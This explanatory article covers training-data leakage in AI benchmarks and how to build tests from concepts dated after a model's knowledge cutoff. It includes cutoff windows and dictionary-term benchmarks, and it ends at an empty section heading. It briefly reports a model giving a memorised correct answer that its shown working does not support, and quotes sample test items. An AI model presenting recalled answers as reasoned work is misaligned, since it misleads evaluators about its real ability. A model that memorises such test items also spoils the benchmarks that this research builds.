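# Building benchmarks from recent events and concepts with language models to avoid training-data leakage

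## Training-data leakage and the idea of testing on recent concepts

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. GSM8K, for example, consists of school arithmetic problems, and HumanEval consists of short programming exercises. Each item comes with its correct answers or an automatic way to check a model's answer, and a model's score is usually the share of items it gets right. Developers publish these scores when they release a large language model, a program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it, and other people read the scores as evidence of what the model can do.

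That reading assumes that the model was not trained on the test items. Training-data leakage, often called contamination, is the presence of test items, their answers, or close variants of either in a model's training data. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), treats a benchmark score as a proxy for the ability that people care about, and leakage is one way the proxy can improve while the ability remains in doubt. A possible remedy is to write questions about events and concepts that became public only after the model's training data end, and to get them from another language model that has more recent information.

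### How test items reach the training data

The simplest way for benchmark problems to leak into training data is copying. Someone quotes a problem on a blog, people work through the solution on a forum, and the developer's web crawler collects both. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six openly documented models, the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models names two more routes: public datasets that include a benchmark's test questions, and synthetic data built from benchmark problems. Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another. The K2 Team produced about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of it for pre-training alone, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text.

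Leaked test questions are harder to trace once they have been rewritten. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) is a training corpus translated across 36 languages. Its makers did not remove benchmark items from the released version, so a test question in the English source can reappear in any of the other languages. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other traces of a benchmark that can remain after a developer deletes the original questions, including solution fragments, records of discussions and samples distilled from other models.

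### Recall in place of ability

OpenAI compares leakage to giving students an exam's problems and solutions before they take it. The students may not memorize every answer, but they will do better than students who didn't see the exam beforehand, and nobody will be able to tell why from the marks.

The system card that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 describes a case in which the model appears to have recalled a benchmark answer from its training data. A problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, asks for a probability as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and then for m + n. The model subtracted the empty set twice and got the wrong fraction, 27,903/32,768. Those two numbers add up to 60,671, but the model answered 237, which is correct. Since it had made only one mistake, it could conceivably have corrected it without showing the correction.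 But Anthropic also found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data, which makes memorization the simpler explanation.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) estimated how much of a model's benchmark score could come from memorized test items. The researchers gave four base models, which have gone through pre-training but no later training, a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after it answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test with their answers, in one case reproducing a typo in the original. Counting only exact matches of complete items, the researchers recovered from ERNIE 96% of HumanEval and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, compared with 9% and 0% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When they marked every recovered item wrong, ERNIE's average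 score over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models.

The recomputed score is too low as an estimate of ability, since a model may well be able to solve a problem that it can also recite. ERNIE's HumanEval score drops from 100 to under 4, which seems implausibly low for writing short programs unaided. Exact matching also misses reworded leaks, which biases the score upward. The practical harm of leakage is that nobody knows what the model would have scored with clean training data.

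A leak can also help a model without containing the answer. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software faults from public code repositories. The tested model sees the description of a fault, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies tests that it cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task whose hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI traced this information to the release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

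### Why filtering the training data is not enough

Developers try to remove test items from training data. The usual filter looks for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens, that a training document shares with a test item, and deletes documents with too much overlap. The K2 Team used runs of eight tokens and scanned all its training data against 208 benchmarks. For the 18 benchmarks on which it reports results, its main count is 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, all of which it removed. Most of the matches were near-exact copies, which the filter is designed to find. The team acknowledges that the filter will not find paraphrased or translated items. *MiST* (2026), a report on training models for cybersecurity, describes much the same limitation.

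*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) explains that benchmark content can enter post-training data, the curated examples used to train a model after pre-training, as paraphrases, translations and other derived samples that string matching misses. NVIDIA therefore also compared embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about, to find suspicious pairs of training sample and test question, and had a language model judge each pair. NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples this way, which matched 1,808 questions from 22 of the 30 benchmarks it checked.

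NVIDIA also tested the method on artificial leaks. It generated more than 10,000 altered versions of known test questions, some only cropped or misspelled and others paraphrased, translated or made more abstract, and mixed them with harmless texts on the same subjects. The judge caught 87.5% of the versions derived from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of computer tasks, and 79.1% of those derived from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and raised one false alarm.

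Standard filters can miss most semantic duplicates, which are training examples that share little wording with a test item but from which a model can learn all it needs to solve that item. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They covered all of the post-training sets and 1% of the pre-training text, and found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in the CodeForces test set and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. All of them together removed 11% for CodeForces and under 1% for MBPP.

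The figure for MBPP depends partly on what counts as leakage. One of its tasks is to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain a function that does so, which could be considered leakage or ordinary study material. The training experiments are harder to dismiss. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, although the model had seen no duplicates of the other half. Accuracy stayed flat on a related benchmark, but the comparison is weak because Olmo 3 scores near chance there. With duplicates mixed in at four items in 10,000, the rate they estimate for real training data, the gain on the other half was still 10 to 11 points. If that holds more widely, removing the leaked items from a test still leaves the score inflated, because leakage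 also raises accuracy on the remaining items.

Better matching would not help an outsider, because only the developer can run the filter. Someone who tests a closed model has to rely on the developer's account of what the training data contain.

### Choosing questions that the data cannot contain

A tester can keep the questions secret, and OpenAI has said that it will invest in privately written tests. It also calls the approach resource-intensive, and secrecy keeps other researchers from inspecting the questions. The alternative is to rely on dates. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date that its developer states as the end of its training data. Nobody can write an account of an event before it happens, so a question about something that first became public after the cutoff should have no source, copy or paraphrase in the training data. (Stated cutoffs are sometimes wrong.)

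The method involves two language models. The benchmark measures the ability of one, the tested model. The other, the generator, proposes recent concepts or writes the questions and answers about them. The generator needs information that the tested model lacks, either from later training data or from a search tool. Recent concepts are real events, entities, terms, laws, products or ideas that first became public after a given date.

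Suppose the tested model's training data end in December 2019 and the generator's end two years later. A tester asks the generator for things that became public in 2020. The generator proposes Sputnik V, the Russian COVID-19 vaccine announced that August, and writes a question asking whether it is a satellite, a vaccine, a space telescope or a football club. A model that can only guess from the name will probably pick the satellite. The tested model's developer did not need to filter the training data, because they were collected before there was anything about the vaccine to remove.

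The example also shows that a benchmark of this kind goes out of date and has to be replaced repeatedly. The question is useless for testing a current model, whose training data will include many texts about Sputnik V. The generator's own errors and preferences also end up in the test.

### Testing knowledge and testing skill

The question about Sputnik V tests only whether a model can identify Sputnik V. This can be useful for checking how far a model's knowledge extends, whether it indicates when it lacks information, or whether a search tool or later training has filled the gap. But a wrong answer from the 2019 model isn't evidence of poor reasoning, because the model was trained before Sputnik V existed.

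Other testers want to measure a general skill, such as reading, reasoning or classification, on material that the model cannot have memorised. The item then has to supply the facts. The generator might write a short passage explaining that Sputnik V is given as two injections three weeks apart, which use different carrier viruses and are not interchangeable. It could then ask whether a clinic with only first-dose vials left can complete a patient's course. The answer is no, and the passage gives the 2019 model all the facts it needs to work that out. If the generator leaves out the passage, or writes one that assumes knowledge of later events, the item tests knowledge even though it is labelled a reasoning test, and older models appear to reason poorly only because they were trained earlier.

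A question about a recent subject can still rely on familiar logic, as when the generator puts a 2020 vaccine into a common type of puzzle. The MuSR experiment suggests that practice on items with the same logic can be enough to raise a score. Using recent subjects therefore protects a test of knowledge, where each item tests only a fact, better than it protects a test of skill.

### Early versions, 2022 to 2024

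Researchers sorted questions by date before they used language models to generate them. Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed *Entity Cloze By Date* to test what models know about entities and how they reason about entities absent from their training data. They collected about 2,100 entities that Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia, dates to the years 2017 to 2021. They then took sentences from the entities' Wikipedia articles and blanked out a few words in each, producing some 35,000 cloze (fill-in-the-blank) questions. In a sentence about what mRNA vaccines do not affect or reprogram, for example, the missing words are "DNA inside the cell".

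Onoe and colleagues scored models by perplexity, which is higher when a model gives the correct words lower probability. T5, an early Google model, had a perplexity of 15.4 on entities from 2017 to 2019 and 19.4 on those from 2020 and 2021, which were too recent for its training data. The gap could partly reflect a different mix of topics, as they note. A second test gives stronger evidence that the missing training data mattered. Adding a one-sentence definition of the entity before the question helped more with the newer entities, lowering perplexity from 19.4 to 13.6, compared with a drop from 15.4 to 11.7 for the older ones. The dataset's dates are not always a reliable sign that a concept is new, since it places RNA vaccines in 2020, although immunologists had been publishing on them for many years.

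*LiveBench* (White, Dooley et al., 2024) tested general skills and replaced its questions on a schedule. Its tasks included correcting typing errors in the abstract of a new scientific paper and putting the shuffled sentences of a recent film's plot summary back in order. A program scored the answers against a fixed key. Each update replaced about a sixth of the questions, so that the whole set would be replaced in roughly six months, and the newest questions stayed private for a month. White and colleagues called the benchmark "contamination-limited", a suitably cautious term because some of its mathematics questions were adapted from competitions up to 11 months old. A model with a training cutoff after those competitions could already have seen the original problems.

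## Why a concept's date can prevent leakage, and when it does not

A recent concept protects a test because of the order of three dates. Let d be the concept's first public date, meaning the earliest public mention that anyone can find. Let T be the date of the last text in a tested model's training data, and let G be the generator's own cutoff. An item about the concept is safe for the tested model if d comes after T. When a benchmark compares several models, d has to come after the latest T among them, because one model with leaked items is enough to spoil the ranking. A generator that works from memory adds a second condition, since it can propose the concept only if d comes no later than G. The two conditions leave a usable window:

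latest T < d ≤ G

If any tested model's data run as late as the generator's, the window is empty.

Whether a question can leak depends on the date of the concept it asks about, not the date the question was written. Zhang and Stadie (2026) explain why in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, using forecasting questions about the past, such as whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. If the recession comes, it settles the answer, and people write about it. A model trained on those reports can recall the outcome even if the question appears nowhere in its training data. Writing a new question today about a 2024 event therefore does not prevent leakage if the model's training data run to 2026.

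The argument covers only what a model learned in training. Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, a method for auditing what models remember about past dates, warns that several recent models search the web by default. A tester has to turn that off. (An item can also meet the date condition and still be answerable from older knowledge, which is a separate weakness.)

### A worked example

*BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) lists the cutoffs that developers state for eight models. Suppose that Claude Opus 5.5, which has the latest cutoff, generates concepts from memory. If a cutoff given as a month means the end of that month, the windows are as follows.

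| Tested model | Stated cutoff | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | September 2025 | nine months |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | November 2025 | seven months |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | December 2025 | six months |
| GLM 5.3 | January 2026 | five months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | three months |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | two months |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18 May 2026 | six weeks |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | June 2026 | none |

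A test of the first seven models together can only use Luna's six-week window, however old the other models are. A test of all eight has no window. Using another Claude model as the generator would not help, because Anthropic lists a June 2026 cutoff for all four models in its current comparison. Telling Opus 5.5 to ignore what it knows would not create a window either, because models keep using that knowledge despite the instruction.

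People usually most want to test the newest models, and a generator with a later cutoff may not exist until the next release. Testing these models therefore requires a generator with a search tool or a supply of dated documents, so that the date of the latest document replaces the generator's cutoff. Li and colleagues built their benchmark this way, starting with 404,019 records from PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. The records first became public between July and September 2026, after every cutoff in the table. Language models sorted the records and turned suitable papers into neutral research questions, with the papers' findings as the answer key. After further screening, 25 tasks remained. One of the sorting models, GPT-6 Luna, has a cutoff in May, before the records became public, but it could sort them because it was given the abstracts.

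### What a stated cutoff covers

The table treats each stated cutoff as T, the date of the last training text. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers give this date to warn users when answers may become unreliable, and do not guarantee that the model saw nothing later. The date may cover only pre-training, while the developer continues to collect users' preferences for post-training. Anthropic says the training data of Claude Sonnet 5.5 includes public web text, private datasets, synthetic data from other models and possibly users' feedback and bug reports. A cutoff for the web text may not apply to the other data, and synthetic data from a newer model could contain facts from after the cutoff. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) observes that it is hard for outsiders to find out whether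 the developer of a closed model has kept training it on newer material.

Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which has a stated cutoff of October 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model replied that there was no public record of a meeting. They then added a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question, stating that the model's cutoff was November 2023, and the model correctly answered 15 November in San Francisco. This is weak evidence that text from after the stated cutoff got into the training data. The official announcement came on 8 November, but newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that the model could have guessed the date. The case is better evidence that a model's denial does not show ignorance, since one line of instruction changed the answer.

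A system prompt can also give a model facts from after its training. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces one in which Anthropic tells Claude about a suspension of two models in June 2026 and notes that the events came after Claude's training data. This affects testers who use the AI company's own app, but those who use the API normally write the system prompt themselves and can leave such news out.

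Testers sometimes get a model's cutoff date wrong. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) gives the stated cutoff of Claude Opus 4.7 as "early 2025", but Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026. The mistake did little harm there because the forecasting questions closed in September 2026 or later. But if someone had relied on the wrong date and built a benchmark from events in the summer of 2025, all of those events would have fallen within the model's training period. Even a careful tester can be misled, because the same Anthropic page gives August 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Anthropic's *Models overview* gives August 2025 as the date through which that model's knowledge is reliable and January 2026 as the end of its training data.

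The safest substitute for T is the day the developer released the model. Paleka and colleagues call this a strict upper bound, because most developers don't change the weights (the numbers set during training) of a version they have released. But using the release date can shorten the window of usable dates. Claude Fable 5's training data end in January 2026, and it was released on 9 June. If Opus 5.5 is the generator and works from memory, the window is five months counting from the stated cutoff, but three weeks counting from the release date. Paleka and colleagues also suggest a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff, but they note that the gap between cutoff and release has been shrinking, so the two rules may give similar dates.

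### Measuring where knowledge ends

A tester who doubts a model's stated cutoff can measure its effective cutoff, the date after which the model has little or no knowledge. The most direct way is to ask the model about events in date order and see where its answers fail. To build *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by story and used the model DeepSeek-V3 to extract some 8,400 questions. They read all the questions and kept 1,713, about seven for each week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. One question is who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024.

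Each tested model answers all the questions without search and may reply that it does not know. DeepSeek-V3 scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 against the correct one. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.81 and 0.83). An algorithm called PELT then finds change points in the scores by dividing the sequence into stretches, each with its own average. It chooses the division that fits the scores best after subtracting a penalty for each break, so a break appears only where the average shifts enough to outweigh the penalty. The number of breaks does not have to be set in advance.

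For some models, the last break falls close to the stated cutoff. Grok-4 averaged 1.67 points until November 2024, its stated cutoff, and had a second break in January 2025. For others, the last break comes much earlier. GPT-OSS-120B's only break is in September 2023, ten months before the July 2024 cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues list for it. A break well after the stated cutoff is more worrying for benchmark builders. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, has a stated cutoff of September 2021. Its score fell that month and again in April 2022, which suggests that it had some knowledge of the seven months in between. Questions about those months would have passed a check against the stated cutoff.

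Many models also show an earlier break. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 points up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the first drop marks the end of an initial round of training, with thinner updates later. But their results put the first break of 11 models from nine companies in the same two weeks of February 2023, and so many companies are unlikely to have ended a round of training at once. A change in the questions, or in the news text available to everyone, would explain the coincidence better. The last break matters more for leakage, because a model that answers some questions about a period must have had text about it.

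A model's measured cutoff also depends on what the questions are about. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as monthly inflation and month-end share prices, by asking them to pick the right value from a few close alternatives. GPT-5's knowledge ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September. Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance on facts from after the middle of 2021, ten quarters before its stated cutoff of December 2023. On the news questions of Pęzik and colleagues, the same model's last break comes in September 2023, more than two years later, presumably because a model can know about widely reported events from long after the last monthly figures it knows. A tester should therefore measure the effective cutoff on the kind of material the benchmark will use.

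Measured cutoffs tend to be earlier than official ones. Jia repeatedly asked 15 models for the market outcome that followed a given past date. The last month with more than a minimal rate of recall was taken as the model's cutoff. Twelve models had a measurable cutoff, and seven of those also had an official one. The measured cutoff was up to eight months earlier than the official one for five models, the same for one, and later for one by a month, which is within the method's margin of error.

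Items from the months between an early effective cutoff and a later stated one can still leak. The effective cutoff is measured as an average, and a model that fails most questions about a month may still have seen the article behind a particular item. A model may also refuse to answer questions about dates after its official cutoff even though it has the knowledge, which is why Pęzik and colleagues count refusals separately. A model's own account of what it knows is also unreliable. Qian and colleagues found that GPT-5 chose the right value for 61% of the facts it said it did not know, against about 27% for guessing. Measurement can show that a stated cutoff is too early, as with GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it cannot show that a stated cutoff is later than necessary. For a tested model, T should therefore be the latest date that any of the evidence supports.

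### Thin knowledge of the last months

A model's effective cutoff can be earlier than its stated one because people keep writing about an event for years, in encyclopedia entries, court judgments, textbooks and passing references. A model whose data end two months after the event is trained on only the first reports. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes model knowledge as "thin on anything rare, recent, or niche".

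*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term effective cutoff, found two further causes in the training data of openly documented models. The paper compared how well each model predicted monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023. One of the RedPajama models, whose training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, predicted the 2019 versions best. The first cause was that new web crawls contained many old pages, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles on other sites. The second was that developers' filters for removing duplicates missed copies with small differences, so several old versions of an article can outweigh the current one.

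Zhang and Stadie write that training data cover recent periods more densely. This can be true across years even though coverage drops in the final months before the training cutoff. The web holds more text about 2024 than about 2004, but later writing about those final months had not yet appeared when the data were collected.

Some developers now publish two dates for this reason. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information through July 2025 but describes the model's knowledge as most extensive and reliable through January 2025, six months earlier. The gap is five months for Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and Opus 4.7 has none.

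The window formula needs a different kind of date for each model. For the tested model, it should use the end of the training data, because a single stray document can leak an item. The generator has to know a concept well enough to write a correct question about it, so the earlier date through which its knowledge is reliable is the better estimate of G. Suppose that Sonnet 4.6 generates questions from memory to test Haiku 4.5, whose training data end in July 2025. Sonnet's knowledge is reliable only through August 2025, so the window is one month, not the six months we would get by using the end of Sonnet's training data, January 2026. If Opus 5.5's knowledge were likewise reliable only until five months before June 2026, its two-month window for GPT-6 Astra would disappear, and its window for Qwen3.8 27B would shrink from nine months to four.

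A generator can still recall some things from the last months of its training data, but they will mostly be the events that got the heaviest coverage, so a benchmark built on them will have few obscure subjects. The shortage may be severe in specialised fields. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well models check academic citations, found that GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 41.3% of genuine papers from 2024 and 2025 as suspect, although they fell within its stated training window. A model that makes this mistake so often is a poor source of recent research topics, at least without search.

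### Finding the first public date

Even if T is exactly right, the argument fails if a concept is older than it looks. For example, researchers often post a preprint, a version that has not been peer reviewed, months before a journal publishes the paper. Li and colleagues dated every paper by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, on the journal's website or in a print issue. This rule excluded 95 candidates that seemed to fall within their three months but had earlier preprints.

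A change of name can also make a concept seem newer than it is. The vaccine in the earlier example was named Sputnik V in August 2020, but its developers had started trials in June under the name Gam-COVID-Vac. A tester who searches only for "Sputnik V" will date the vaccine to August and consider it safe for testing a model whose training data end in July. But those data could already include information about the vaccine's design and trials under its earlier name.

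The date of a news article also does not reliably date the facts in it. The generator in LLMLagBench used an article from April 2022 to produce a question about which horse won the 2021 Grand National, a fact that had been public for a year. Pęzik and colleagues removed the question by hand.

Search engines and databases can also give documents the wrong date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and restricted the results to the preceding months. One result dated January 2024 mentioned the prize, probably because someone had updated the page without changing the date. Li and colleagues found that databases fill in 1 January when they lack the month and day of publication. Both errors make text look older than it is. A tester choosing concepts will therefore discard some good ones, which is tolerable.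 The errors are more dangerous when the tested model may search for documents up to a certain date, because a page dated too early can pass the filter and give away the answer. Missing a preprint or a former name, by contrast, makes a concept look newer than it is, and a leaked item then enters the benchmark as a clean one.

### Expiry

Like the question about Sputnik V, every item goes out of date once a developer trains a model on data from after d. Keeping the items secret does not prevent this, because reports of the event will still enter the training data.

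A question can be safe for one model but not for another of the same generation. Fable 5's training data end in January 2026, while *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives May 2026 as the cutoff of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic launched later. A question about an event in March 2026 is therefore clean for Fable 5 but may have leaked to Opus 5. Li and colleagues expect their benchmark to expire once the cutoffs of tested models pass September 2026, but its papers date from July onwards, so some of the tasks will become unsafe before then.

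The older results remain valid, because nothing published now can enter the training data of a model whose training is over. *Re-Search* (2026) tests how well six models can rediscover the ideas of 200 papers from a 2026 machine-learning conference by asking yes-or-no questions. It leaves out the newest models because of contamination. Li and colleagues can run their selection process again on later papers, and Jia adds new months to the audit while keeping each published result tied to its original period. But a model's score on a new set of questions cannot be directly compared with another model's score on an old set, which may have been easier. Running the older models on the new set solves this, if their developers still offer them.

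## How recent concepts are found and turned into questions

Questions about recent concepts go out of date, so a tester needs a steady supply of new ones. The generator can recall recent concepts from its own training or find them with a search tool. The tester can also take concepts from dictionary updates, slang sites or news articles, so the generator only has to write the questions. Finally, the tester can invent concepts, which removes the problem of dates but creates other problems.

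### Recall and search

Asking a model to recall concepts is the simplest method, since it takes only a prompt, but few researchers seem to have relied on it for recent ones. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) comes closest. It tests whether models can ignore what they learned after a given date. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to list major events since 1960 that changed the state of the world, and to write questions and answers about them. They also had it list words whose meanings had shifted, and added more from Merriam-Webster's Time Traveler, an online tool that sorts words by the year of their first known use. One of the words is "TikTok", which meant the sound of a clock before it became the name of an app.

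They removed near-duplicates, put every question to three other models, and discarded it if none of them gave the expected answer. Then they read the remaining items and removed the ambiguous ones, which left 675 questions about events and 303 about words. We can't work out from these counts how often GPT-4o's recall was wrong, because they include only the questions that passed the checks. No other study seems to have measured the error rate of recall alone.

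The check by other models would not work for recent concepts. It keeps an item only if at least one other model can answer it, so it would discard even accurate items about concepts that appear only in the generator's training data. To check such an item, the tester has to find a document that confirms it, so they could start with a search instead.

A search can return a source and a date along with each concept. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026), a study of attacks that steer the decisions of AI agents, includes 300 real concepts from four fields, such as cosmetic ingredients and employment law. Each concept has a web address and a first public date, which for a law is the day the bill was introduced, not the day it was signed. The concepts form two groups, one recent and one somewhat older. In both groups, the researchers included only niche concepts without a Wikipedia article,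 and they matched the names for length, digits and capital letters. A difference in a model's behaviour between the groups is therefore more likely to come from recency than from fame or odd spelling.

### From dictionary entry to question

Dictionary editors also search for new concepts and publish lists of what they add. In *NewTerm*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2024) used these lists to build a benchmark that they planned to renew every year. They collected about 4,200 terms that the Cambridge, Collins and Oxford dictionaries added between January 2022 and March 2023, and 2,900 from the following twelve months. From each batch they chose 300 terms, divided equally among new words, new phrases and old words with new meanings.

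Deng and colleagues used two measurements to choose terms. The first was the number of Google results that contained the exact term before the collection period began. The second was how closely an older model could guess the term's dictionary definition from its spelling alone, as scored by a program. For the 2022 batch, the older model was a version of GPT-4 whose training data ended in September 2021. Deng and colleagues kept the terms with poor guesses, taking those with the fewest Google results as new words and phrases and those with the most as old words with new meanings. The guessing step removes terms whose spelling reveals their meaning. It should also remove terms that the older model had already learned, because it would define those correctly too.

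The same version of GPT-4 wrote the questions for both years. It could do so without having been trained on the terms, because the prompt supplied each definition. (The prompt even presented every term as an invention, beginning "I create a new term".)

One of the terms is "wokely", an adjective meaning of little worth, poor or paltry. Anyone guessing from the spelling would probably think of the political sense of "woke" instead. GPT-4 used the word in three types of question, and Deng and colleagues show how Llama-3 70B, an open model from Meta, answered each one.

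The first type of question is about cause and effect. GPT-4 wrote two sentences joined by a fixed phrase such as "As an effect", and the second had to follow from the meaning of the new term. The first sentence became the question and the second became the correct answer. For example, one question was "The book's cover was described as wokely by several reviewers", and the correct answer was that the book struggled to attract attention in shops.

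The wrong options took more work because models are poor at writing answers that are relevant but wrong. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest four kinds of related terms: synonyms, antonyms, alternatives based on the spelling, and simple words that cover part of the meaning. They then replaced the new term with a related one and had GPT-4 complete the paragraph again. The completion should fit the related term but not the new one. In the question for "wokely", the three wrong effects are that readers rushed to buy the book, that sales surged, and that the publisher brought out a special edition with a velvet cover. Llama-3 chose the correct answer, but that answer is the only bad news among the four options, so someone who had never seen the word could pick it as the odd one out.

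In the second type, the related terms are the wrong options. The example sentence describes goods at a flea market as "distinctly" something, which made it hard to find a satisfying purchase. The options are "spokely", "cokely", "wokely" and "worthy". Llama-3 chose "worthy", which contradicts the rest of the sentence. However, "spokely" and "cokely" appear to come from the spelling step and are not ordinary English words, so a reader who rules out "worthy" still has to guess among three unfamiliar strings. In other questions of this type, a related term is the right answer, which stops a model from scoring well by always choosing the strangest word.

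In the third type of question, a model judges whether a sentence using the new term makes sense. GPT-4 wrote "His contributions to the project were considered wokely, barely making any impact", which fits the definition of "wokely", but Llama-3 rejected it. GPT-4 also created sentences that should be rejected by rewriting correct ones to misuse the term.

GPT-4 then answered the questions with the definition in the prompt, and could choose several options. Deng and colleagues discarded a question if GPT-4 did not choose the intended answer. They also removed any wrong option that GPT-4 chose, and discarded the question if fewer than four options remained. If a term still had several questions of one type, they kept the one whose wording was least predictable to another model. This gave 900 questions for each year.

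### What human checkers removed, and what was left

Two crowd workers and a master's student in language processing then answered the questions, also with access to the definitions. The student settled disagreements. Agreement among the three was 0.70 on Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two annotators. The final human answer matched the answer key for 81.06% of the questions, and keeping only those left 744 questions for 2022 and 715 for 2023.

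In about half of the mismatches, either a multiple-choice question had no acceptable answer or a sentence was wrongly marked as sensible or not sensible. Deng and colleagues attribute these errors to GPT-4 misunderstanding the term, even though it had the definition. In another 22%, the annotators accepted more than one option, and in the remaining 27% they chose a different one. Among 50 cause-and-effect questions from 2022, 12% of the question sentences misused the new term. Before filtering, 27% of the options meant to be wrong were reasonable answers.

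Deng and colleagues argue that the human check is optional. When they scored 15 models on the 2022 questions before and after it, accuracy changed by an average of only 1.59 points. They also report that the ranking stayed the same, though in their table of averages three pairs of neighbouring models, each less than a point apart, swap places. But the two sets share five questions in six, so the scores could hardly have differed much. The check did somewhat change the benchmark's main result, the gain from having the definition, which averages 29.5 points with human filtering and 26.4 without. Skipping the check may be acceptable for a rough ranking, but it understates how much not knowing the terms lowers scores.

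Over both years, models scored an average of 25.63 points lower without the definitions than with them. The questions are otherwise identical, so this is good evidence that the missing meanings caused the drop. Larger models were affected about as much as smaller ones. GPT-4's scores warrant more caution. The version that wrote and filtered the questions scored 98.9% on the 2022 set with definitions, but Deng and colleagues had already discarded questions that it got wrong in that setting.

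Even without definitions, the average score was 57.7% for 2022 and 66.2% for 2023, compared with about 33% for random guessing. Some models may have already learned some of the terms. Clues in the questions probably explain much of the remaining gap, as in the "wokely" question, where only one option is bad news. Deng and colleagues examined 135 wrong answers from ChatGPT and found three kinds of mistake. The model ignored the new term and relied on the rest of the sentence, chose a familiar word that didn't fit, or took the term literally. For example, it interpreted "tall relative", which means an influential patron, as a relative who is tall.

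To see whether the method depends on GPT-4, Deng and colleagues repeated it for the 2022 terms with Claude 2.1 as the generator. The table shows how often the answer key matched the human answers.

| Question type | Written by GPT-4 | Written by Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 77.8% | 65.8% |
| Fill in the blank | 85.0% | 76.7% |
| Does the sentence make sense? | 84.4% | 86.6% |

Claude did worst on the cause-and-effect questions, which take the most steps to write. GPT-4 and Llama-3 70B came first and second on both versions. Deng and colleagues describe the rankings as consistent, but some weaker models changed places. The smaller Baichuan-2 model scored below Llama-3 8B on GPT-4's version and above it on Claude's.

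The benchmark's biggest weakness is that it dates terms by when dictionary editors added them, which is often years after people started using them. Editors also add old words that earlier editions missed. One of the 2022 terms is "stochastic parrot", a name for a language model that produces fluent text without understanding it. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues used the phrase in the title of a well-known paper in March 2021, six months before GPT-4's training data ends. The definition of "wokely" also reads more like an entry for an old word than for a new one. The spelling test detects such terms only if the older model can define them. A dictionary's update list is a good source of candidates, but the tester still has to find out when each term first appeared in public.

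Later training did not reliably teach models the new terms. Deng and colleagues compared two older models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, with successors whose training data ran to the second half of 2023. When not given definitions, the successors scored an average of 3.57 points higher on the 2022 terms and 0.10 points higher on those from 2023. The small gain for 2022 is consistent with models knowing little about rare words. A new term can therefore remain difficult for some time after it may have entered the training data.

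### Slang and the day's news

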